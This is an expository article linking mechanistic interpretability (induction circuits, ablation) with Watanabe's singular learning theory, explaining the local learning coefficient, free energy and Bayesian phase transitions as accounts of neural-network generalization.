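# Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability: connecting circuits in neural networks to statistical accounts of generalization

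## Two ways to explain a trained network

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give exactly the same predictions. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that began in 2023, uses the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training. Its proponents hope to connect the reverse engineering of trained networks to find out what they compute with statistical learning theory, which aims to explain why a model fitted to one set of data does well on another. These two bodies of work have mostly developed separately.

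A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights; write $w$ for all of them together. A loss function $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on a single example with input $x$ and correct output $y$. The training loss is the average over the $n$ examples in the training set:

$$L_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

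Training lowers this loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, moves the parameters a short way in that direction, and repeats. The population loss $L(w)$ is the average loss over the whole distribution from which the examples came. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. A network generalizes if it performs well on data not used in its training. Unless otherwise stated, that means new data from the same distribution, though some of the hardest questions concern data from a different one.

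### The random-label experiments

A low training loss does not guarantee a low population loss, because a flexible enough function can memorize the training answers. Statistical learning theory traditionally addressed this problem with generalization bounds. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay, roughly paraphrases such a bound: if the class of functions a model can express is not too complicated for the amount of training data, then any function in the class that fits those data well will also do well on the full distribution. But by the mid-2010s, networks were very complicated by every standard measure. Taken at face value, the bounds implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters would not be useful, yet networks with tens of millions were beating every other method at image recognition. Theorists hoped to find a subtler measure by which the networks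 were simple.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that hope much harder to sustain. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random class, so the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on this data, using the same architectures, optimizer and settings as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so, but did no better than guessing on the test set. The figures below are for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

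| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | true | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

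On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without any tuning for that task. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, towards the 90% expected from random guessing.

Consider what this does to a measure of capacity. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$ is the average, over random labels $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, of the best agreement that any function in the class can reach with those labels:

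$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\;\; \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

This nearly describes the experiment, but with two labels instead of ten. If the model class can fit any random labelling, the value is about 1 and the resulting bound is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's behaviour depends on any single training example, fails because it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels. It therefore has the same value for the Inception network that scores 86% on the test set and the one that scores 10%.

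Regularization, meaning any technique that discourages complicated fits, does not save the argument, because networks still generalize without it. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, so regularizers do help, but 59.80% is still about six hundred times better than chance. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes much the same puzzle: the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple model class.

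However, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* notes that the experiment rules out only measures based entirely on the class of functions and on features of the algorithm that don't depend on the data. It doesn't rule out measures that depend on the specific parameters reached by training on a specific dataset. So it makes sense to ask which of the many parameter settings that fit the training data will also do well on new data.

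Zhang and colleagues asked why some exact fits generalize better than others in linear models with more parameters than examples, where infinitely many settings fit the data exactly. They found that neither the curvature of the loss nor the size of the parameters was an adequate explanation. In a linear model, the matrix of second derivatives is the same at every exact fit, so curvature cannot distinguish good fits from bad. (The training loss depends on the parameters $w$ only through the model's outputs on the training inputs, so the loss around one exact fit is a shifted copy of the loss around any other. No measure of the loss's local shape can therefore explain why one exact fit generalizes better than another.) SGD that starts from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, and that fit often generalizes well. But on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised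 this norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

### Circuits and how to test them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, take a trained network apart and look for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which occurs in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It holds a vector of information at each position, and its attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, weights the earlier positions by how well their keys match the query, and copies information from them in proportion to those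 weights.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use the sequence A B C A B as their example. If the pattern repeats, C comes next. Two heads in different layers produce that prediction:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of C now carries the information that B preceded it.
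2. An induction head, in the later layer, builds its keys from that information. At the final B its query matches the key at C, so the head attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

The circuit works whatever A, B and C are, even if they are random tokens, because it implements a rule rather than storing a table of common word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that shows this matching and copying behaviour on repeated random sequences. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The circuit needs two layers and, as this predicts, one-layer transformers show little in-context learning. When they altered the architecture so that each key could mix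 in the previous token's key, which makes the first head unnecessary, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too.

The usual check on a proposed circuit is ablation: remove or replace the output of some components $S$ and measure how much the prediction depended on them. Barez and colleagues define the effect on an input $x$ as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_S(x) = M_{\text{intact}}(x) - M_{\text{ablated}}(x)$$

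Here $M$ measures the behaviour in question, first with the whole network running normally and then with the output of $S$ replaced by zero, by an average over many inputs, or by the output of the same components on an altered input. If the score drops, the components were necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, one replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Small circuits seldom do well on both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

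Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning in small transformers with only attention heads came from the induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for models that also had MLP layers, which transform each position separately, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. They also noted that removing one head can understate its importance if another does a similar job.

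Later ablations have both strengthened and complicated this account. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head from language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. However, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, mainly to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate.

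These findings concern different behaviours, so they conflict less than they seem to. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same three models, removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. An ablation result always depends on the chosen score, which matters when trying to match a circuit with a statistical quantity.

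### What each account leaves out

Someone who understands a network's induction circuit completely, down to the weights, can explain how the network continues A B C A B and predict what it will do with sequences nobody has tried. This understanding does not explain why training produced that circuit, since there is at least one other way to do the job. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this mechanism, the earlier head, working at the final B, attends to the first B and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Architecture explains part of the difference, because the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not hold positional information in a form that would allow this. But when a network has the capacity for several mechanisms, or for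 memorizing much of its training text, architecture alone does not explain which solution training produces.

The statistical account, by contrast, can explain how well a network generalizes without explaining how it works. A good theory of generalization might explain why the Inception network gets 14% of its test images wrong rather than 50%, but not what the network detects in an image. Two networks with the same population loss can work by different methods, and the difference may show only when the data change. On some narrow body of text, a table of word pairs might predict about as well as an induction circuit, but the table would be useless on repeated random tokens.

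### Singular learning theory and the developmental programme

Singular learning theory is largely the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed it from the late 1990s. Textbook statistics mostly assumes regular models, in which different parameters give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which records how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction, has full rank. For such models, the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after seeing the data, narrows into a Gaussian around the best parameter. For layered networks, according to *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, the matrix is singular and the posterior does not converge to a Gaussian. One reason is that in many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes no output. Daniel Murfet, a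 mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the subject would be a boring technicality if such symmetries were the only reason. The theory is interesting because different kinds of solution have different amounts of degeneracy, the freedom to move the parameters without changing the loss, or while changing it only at high order. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, gave a way to calculate what is now called the learning coefficient, which measures this degeneracy. The theory implies that the posterior trades accuracy against degeneracy, and that it can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

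Murfet came to the theory as an algebraic geometer. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked what it could contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, he first answered that it had nothing to offer. By the middle of 2023 he had changed his mind. That July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and colleagues (2023) set out a research programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. It was motivated by the idea that structure forms in a network step by step, through transitions during training, much as organs form in an embryo, so one can understand the finished network by following the transitions one at a time. Induction heads, which appear abruptly, were one of their two main examples. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense. They admitted that this is far from obvious, because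 a training run moves a single point through parameter space, and in physics a single particle has no phase transitions. They hoped to detect such changes, trace them to particular weights, and perhaps stop a dangerous capability from forming.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged several ways this could fail. Most of the important structure might form gradually. Transitions might be too frequent to sort, or each might involve most of the network, or the resulting pieces might never add up to an understanding of the whole. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, thought the agenda was among the most interesting in the field but doubted that it should focus on transitions. Kosoy would have focused on generalization, which the theory might explain with or without transitions. Kosoy also thought two things were missing, a link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which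 is computationally intractable, and an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

### Four tests

Doubts like these suggest four tests for any theory meant to connect circuits to generalization. A theory could pass one without passing the rest. For example, a quantity that tracked circuits faithfully but had no bearing on test error would be useful for finding structure, but it would leave the random-label puzzle unsolved.

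1. The theory predicts which solution training selects. Where two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, it should name the winner, preferably in advance, and it should do so for SGD as well as for an ideal Bayesian learner.
2. Its quantities belong to circuits that researchers have identified independently, for instance by ablation. A number that moves at some point in training is weak evidence until someone can tie the movement to particular components.
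3. Those quantities bear on test error. At a minimum they should separate the two Inception networks that differ only in their training labels and score 86% and 10%.
4. Intervening on the quantities changes the outcome. Olsson and colleagues did something like this for a circuit when they altered the keys and in-context learning appeared in one-layer models. A theory of selection should permit the same kind of experiment on its own terms: change what it identifies as the cause, and training should arrive at a different circuit.

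## The learning coefficient and what it says about generalization

Singular learning theory's candidate for these tests is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$. It measures how degenerate the loss is near a particular setting of the parameters, for a particular data distribution. The random-label experiments therefore do not rule it out in the way they ruled out Rademacher complexity, which is the same for every network in a class. For an ideal Bayesian learner with enough data, a simple formula relates the expected test loss to $\lambda$.

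### Regular and singular models

The theory treats a network as a statistical model $p(y|x,w)$, which assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given the input $x$ and the parameters $w$. The loss on an example is $-\log p(y|x,w)$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has this form. So does squared error, up to constants, if the noise is Gaussian.

In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has full rank everywhere. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls every other model singular. Fitting a line $y = ax + b$ to noisy points is a regular problem, but fitting $y = (u+v)x$ is singular because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Neural networks are singular too, but their degeneracy varies from one parameter setting to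 another.

### Degeneracy as volume

Take a parameter setting $w^*$ where the population loss has a local minimum, draw a small ball around it, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ goes to zero, so does the volume, and it does so according to a law that Watanabe discovered:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

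The exponent $\lambda$, a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient at $w^*$. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer, and $c$ is a positive constant. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. Lau and colleagues therefore describe $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. When $\lambda$ is lower, more of the neighbourhood stays within the tolerance as the tolerance shrinks.

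Three two-parameter losses show how this works. Each has a minimum of zero at the origin, and the areas below are for the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | $\lambda$ | Area with loss below $\epsilon$ | Area at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Area at $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | $\pi\epsilon$ | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | $4\epsilon^{1/2} - \epsilon$ | 0.040 | 0.00040 |
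| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 1/4 | $8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.76 | 0.080 |

The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is low only when both parameters are close to zero. The region where it is below $\epsilon$ is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$.

For $(u+v)^2$, the region is a strip along the line $u = -v$. Its width shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ but its length does not shrink, so only one direction contributes to the exponent.

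For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the condition is $|w_1|\,w_2^2 < \sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, $w_1$ can take any value up to 1 if $w_2$ is below $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which contributes an area of $\epsilon^{1/4}$. For larger $w_2$, $w_1$ can only go up to $\sqrt{\epsilon}/w_2^2$, and integrating this from $w_2 = \epsilon^{1/4}$ to 1 gives another $\epsilon^{1/4} - \epsilon^{1/2}$. Adding the two and multiplying by four gives the area in the table. At $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, about a fifth of the whole square counts as a good solution.

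The logarithm in the volume law appears when several directions share the smallest exponent. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$, the low-loss area is $4\epsilon^{1/2} + 2\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of the small network $y = w_2 w_1 x$ when the correct output is always zero.

### Why curvature is not enough

Researchers tried to measure the breadth of a minimum long before the LLC, usually through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This works for a regular model because the loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose radius in each of the $d$ directions is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Multiplying the $d$ radii gives a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$ at every minimum and the curvature affects only the constant $c$.

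For $(u+v)^2$, the Hessian also gives the correct $\lambda$, which is half its rank of 1. But at the origin every second derivative of $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero. The same is true of $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which has $\lambda = 1/2$, and of a completely flat loss, whose volume does not shrink. Curvature alone therefore cannot distinguish these three losses. Lau and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work that measured flatness by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. For a neural network, this logarithm is typically undefined because the determinant is zero.

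Curvature also depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. A smooth, invertible change of variables near $w^*$ can change the Hessian a great deal, but it multiplies $V(\epsilon)$ only by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so the exponent $\lambda$ does not change. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves $\lambda$ the same.

To calculate $\lambda$ in general, one looks for new coordinates $u$ in which the excess loss becomes a single product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, while the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume behaves like $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. A theorem proved by Heisuke Hironaka in 1964 guarantees that such coordinates exist for any analytic loss, though it may take several overlapping patches to cover the region. Then

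$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}$$

where the minimum runs over all patches and all coordinates, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach it. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$ no change is needed, and the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$ gives $u_1^2(1 + u_2^2)$ with a stretching factor of $|u_1|$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, as before. Algebraic geometers call this number the real log canonical threshold, and much of the literature uses that name.

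Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, lists some rules for the learning coefficient $\lambda$. If two losses depend on separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. If the Hessian is singular at some optimal parameter where the prior is positive, then $\lambda$ is less than $d/2$.

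A low $\lambda$ does not make a function simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the best parameter is $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If they come from $f_2$, the best parameter is $w = 0$, the loss grows only as $w^{16}$, and $\lambda = 1/16$. The lookup table is the more degenerate solution because of how the model encodes it. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are better behaved, since their parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made answers, but nobody has shown this.

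### From volume to free energy

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$ over the parameters and, after $n$ examples, has a posterior proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. How much of the posterior lies in a region $U$ depends on the integral of this expression over $U$. The free energy of the region is minus the logarithm of that integral:

$$F_n(U) = -\log \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

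A region with low free energy holds a lot of the posterior.

To see where $\lambda$ comes in, replace the training loss by the population loss and treat the prior as constant. The integral is then $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the integral of $e^{-n(L(w)-L(w^*))}$. Now group the parameters by their excess loss $\epsilon$. The volume at excess loss between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon + d\epsilon$ is $V'(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$, and if $V(\epsilon) = c\,\epsilon^\lambda$, then

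$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\epsilon}\,c\lambda\,\epsilon^{\lambda-1}\,d\epsilon = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. In effect, $n$ examples can distinguish parameters whose losses differ by more than about $1/n$, and the volume of parameters that remain is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula:

$$F_n(U) \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

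This argument ignores the random difference between the training loss and the population loss, and handling that difference is the hard part of Watanabe's proof. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the full form for the whole parameter space. This form replaces the population loss with the training loss at an optimal parameter $w_0$ and subtracts a small correction of $(m-1)\log\log n$. The remaining terms stay bounded in probability as $n$ grows, and the prior affects only those terms. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that such terms can matter a lot when $n$ is small.

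For a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ for each parameter.

### The expected error

The free energy also gives the test loss, by a short argument. Write $F_n$ for the free energy of the whole parameter space. The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the next example, after seeing $n$, is $e^{-F_{n+1}}/e^{-F_n}$. Its loss on that example is therefore $F_{n+1} - F_n$, and the expected loss on new data is the average of this difference. Putting in the formula,

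$$\left[(n+1)L(w_0) + \lambda\log(n+1)\right] - \left[nL(w_0) + \lambda\log n\right] \approx L(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

No learner can get below the entropy $S$ of the data, which is the loss of someone who knows the true distribution. The Bayesian generalization error $G_n$ is the excess over $S$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] \approx L(w_0) - S + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

If the network can represent the true distribution exactly, $L(w_0) = S$ and the expected error is just $\lambda/n$. (Strictly, one cannot subtract two approximations like this, because the neglected terms might also change by something of order $1/n$. Watanabe's theorem establishes the result separately.)

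A regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda = 500$, so with 10,000 examples its expected excess loss is 0.05. A singular model with the same number of parameters and the same data, but with $\lambda = 50$, has an expected excess loss of 0.005. Parameters that the data do not determine do not add to the error as ordinary parameters do.

Watanabe (2026) applied this to wide networks in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. The network has one hidden layer of tanh units, and the data are pure noise around zero, so the true function is zero everywhere. The first model fits only the output weights, while the weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed. The second model fits both sets of weights. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the first has a million parameters and the second has two million. The first model is regular,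 and its error is about $500{,}000/n$. The second is singular, and its error is at most about $13{,}737/n$, at least 36 times smaller.

Fitting twice as many parameters does not make generalization worse here, because letting the hidden weights vary opens up regions where large groups of parameters have almost no effect on the output, and the posterior concentrates there. The example favours the singular model because the target is zero, which makes every hidden unit superfluous. Watanabe treats the result as covering only the redundant part of a network's error. The bound also does not distinguish the two learners when there is one output and many inputs, and it requires far more examples than hidden units.

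### What the theorem assumes

The result needs more than a large $n$. The main conditions are:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and $n$ goes to infinity while the network stays the same size.
- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and the loss is analytic, so that near each point it equals its Taylor series. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, can break this condition because the function has a corner. According to Lau and colleagues, the theory's technical conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and one can often relax them case by case.
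- The prior is positive at the optimal parameters. Jeffreys' prior, which some statisticians favour as an objective choice, is zero at singularities, and with it $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$. The advantage of a singular model then disappears.
- The model has "relatively finite variance". All optimal parameters must give the same predictions. In addition, if $r$ is the amount by which the loss of $w$ exceeds that of $w_0$ on a random example, there must be a constant $c > 0$ with $\mathbb{E}[r] \ge c\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ for every $w$. Roughly, a parameter that is nearly optimal on average cannot be much better on some examples and much worse on others.

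The last condition holds automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. When it fails, the free energy grows differently.

For a local coefficient, $w^*$ must also be at least as degenerate as any equally good parameter nearby, because otherwise the more degenerate neighbour determines the free energy. The global learning coefficient, which is the $\lambda$ in $\lambda/n$ for the whole model, is the smallest local coefficient among the optimal parameters.

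In practice, people worry most about the large-sample limit. Watanabe (in the 2024 review) remarks that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. The small Inception network had 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 training images. With random labels, the lowest possible population loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, which a network reaches by giving every class a probability of 10%. The network that memorized the labels was far from this minimum, so $\lambda/n$ does not describe it.

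Replying to a critic of the theory, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, similarly compared $\lambda/n$ with what the VC dimension, a classical measure of a function class's capacity, provides for binary classification. Unlike the VC dimension, $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the way parameters map to functions, and it describes the average case rather than the worst case. He found this a satisfying answer about Bayesian learning, but acknowledged that people usually train networks by SGD and are often interested in other things, such as behaviour at finite sample sizes.

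### Bayes error and Gibbs error

The $\lambda/n$ result concerns a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. Someone who instead draws a single parameter setting from the posterior and uses it alone will do worse on average. The first learner's loss is the Bayes loss and the second's is the Gibbs loss:

$$B = -\mathbb{E}_X \log \mathbb{E}_w\, p(X|w) \qquad\qquad G = -\mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}_w \log p(X|w)$$

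Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over the posterior and $\mathbb{E}_X$ over new data. The gap between them depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation $\nu$. The log-probability of each training example has a variance over the posterior. Half the sum of these variances, averaged over datasets, approaches $\nu$ as the number of examples grows.

*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) gives four formulas for the case where the model can represent the true distribution. Each formula gives the expected excess over the entropy, to order $1/n$.

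| Loss | Singular model | Regular model with $d$ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, new data | $\lambda/n$ | $d/2n$ |
| Gibbs, new data | $(\lambda+\nu)/n$ | $d/n$ |
| Bayes, training data | $(\lambda-2\nu)/n$ | $-d/2n$ |
| Gibbs, training data | $(\lambda-\nu)/n$ | $0$ |

In a regular model $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, but in a singular model they can differ. The gap between training loss and test loss, which is often what "generalization" means in machine learning, is $2\nu/n$ for both kinds of learner and does not involve $\lambda$. The coefficient $\lambda$ gives the level of the Bayes test loss. One can estimate the gap from the posterior variance without calculating $\lambda$ or $\nu$.

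A network trained by SGD is one parameter setting, not an average over many, so it is closer to the Gibbs case. Therefore, even if SGD sampled from the posterior, $\lambda$ alone would not determine the network's test loss.

### How solutions compete

The free energy formula applies to separate regions of the same network's parameter space as well as to the whole. Suppose the space divides into regions, each with a best parameter $w_k$ and a coefficient $\lambda_k$. The posterior mass of a region is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates, and

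$$F_n \approx \min_k \left[\, nL(w_k) + \lambda_k \log n \,\right]$$

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the degeneracy term only as $\log n$, so with few examples the posterior can concentrate on an inaccurate but highly degenerate solution. As $n$ grows, it moves to more accurate solutions with a higher $\lambda$. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this internal model selection in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

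Suppose solution A has a loss 0.02 higher than solution B, but A has $\lambda = 10$ and B has $\lambda = 50$. Ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior favours A as long as $0.02n < 40\log n$. The two sides are equal when $n/\log n = 2{,}000$, which gives $n \approx 19{,}800$.

| Examples $n$ | Cost of A's extra loss, $0.02n$ | Cost of B's extra $\lambda$, $40\log n$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
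| 1,000 | 20 | 276.3 | $e^{256}$ to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | 200 | 368.4 | $e^{168}$ to 1 for A |
| 19,000 | 380 | 394.1 | 1.3 million to 1 for A |
| 20,000 | 400 | 396.1 | 47 to 1 for B |
| 21,000 | 420 | 398.1 | 3 billion to 1 for B |

The odds go from 10 to 1 for A to 10 to 1 for B over only about 260 additional examples, and people call the change a phase transition because it is so abrupt. Lower-order terms can shift the point where the switch happens, but not by much in this case. If the constant terms favoured A by 10, the switch would come about 560 examples later.

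At the switch, $\lambda$ rises from 10 to 50 and the test loss falls. By the $\lambda/n$ formula, applied to each region separately, B's higher coefficient adds $40/19{,}800 \approx 0.002$ to the expected loss, while its better fit subtracts 0.02. So a lower $\lambda$ means better generalization only between solutions with the same population loss. When a network learns something useful and intricate, its $\lambda$ usually rises, and it predicts better.

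With the same numbers, the posterior does not always concentrate on the solution that predicts best. B's expected test loss is lower than A's when $40/n < 0.02$, or $n > 2{,}000$. Between 2,000 and 19,800 examples, the posterior stays on A although B would do better on new data. This happens because the free energy is the total loss from predicting all $n$ examples in turn, starting with no data. B's early predictions are poor because its parameters take more examples to determine, and B needs many examples, with an advantage of 0.02 on each, to make up for this. Watanabe's 2024 review notes that, in general, the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one with the lowest generalization error.

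If two solutions have the same loss, the linear terms cancel. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) shows that the posterior then increasingly concentrates on the solution with the lower $\lambda$, with odds that grow as $n$ raised to the difference between the coefficients. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that a transition can even lower $\lambda$. Suppose A and B have equal loss and coefficients of 10 and 50, but A occupies such a small part of parameter space that its constant term is higher by 300. B dominates until $40\log n$ exceeds 300, at about 1,800 examples. The posterior then moves to A, and $\lambda$ falls from 50 to 10.

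Regular models do not show these abrupt jumps. Watanabe (2026) observes that when the hidden weights are fixed, more data only sharpen the posterior, and that the jumps appear when the network also learns its hidden weights.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction in a network small enough to check. The network compresses six input features to two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the six from them. Each feature corresponds to a vector in the plane, and good solutions arrange these vectors as regular polygons. A pentagon leaves one feature out and has $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.0687. A hexagon represents all six, with $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.0482. The values of $\lambda$ differ by 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, two weights and a bias, and each adds one half to $\lambda$.

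With these values, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior should shift from pentagon to hexagon near $n = 600$. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size, classified the samples by shape, and found that the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, although they caution that using an asymptotic formula at finite $n$ is hard to justify by theory alone, and that the agreement below about 400 examples should not be given much weight. The result also concerns only the posterior, so it does not establish whether SGD makes the same transition.

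### Networks with known coefficients

Researchers know $\lambda$ exactly for only a few networks. Calculating it requires resolving the singularities of the loss, which are usually not isolated points, and each architecture tends to need its own argument.

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, are the deepest networks with an exact formula for the learning coefficient. Miki Aoyagi found the formula for any number of layers and any widths. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains that the result assumes the true function is linear and the network can represent it. A network of two $d \times d$ matrices has $2d^2$ parameters, and a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = d^2$. When the true function is zero and $d$ is even, the network has $\lambda = 3d^2/8$. When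 Lau and colleagues evaluated the formula on random architectures with 2 to 800 hidden layers, $\lambda$ tended to fall with depth even though the number of parameters rose.

For networks with one hidden layer, the best-understood case has one input, one output and $H$ tanh units, with zero as the true function. Then

$$\lambda = \frac{H + k^2 + k}{4k + 2}, \qquad k = \lfloor\sqrt{H}\rfloor$$

With 100 hidden units, $\lambda$ is 5, while half the parameter count is 100. With 10,000 hidden units, $\lambda$ is 50, while half the parameter count is 10,000. Aoyagi has since obtained coefficients for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025).

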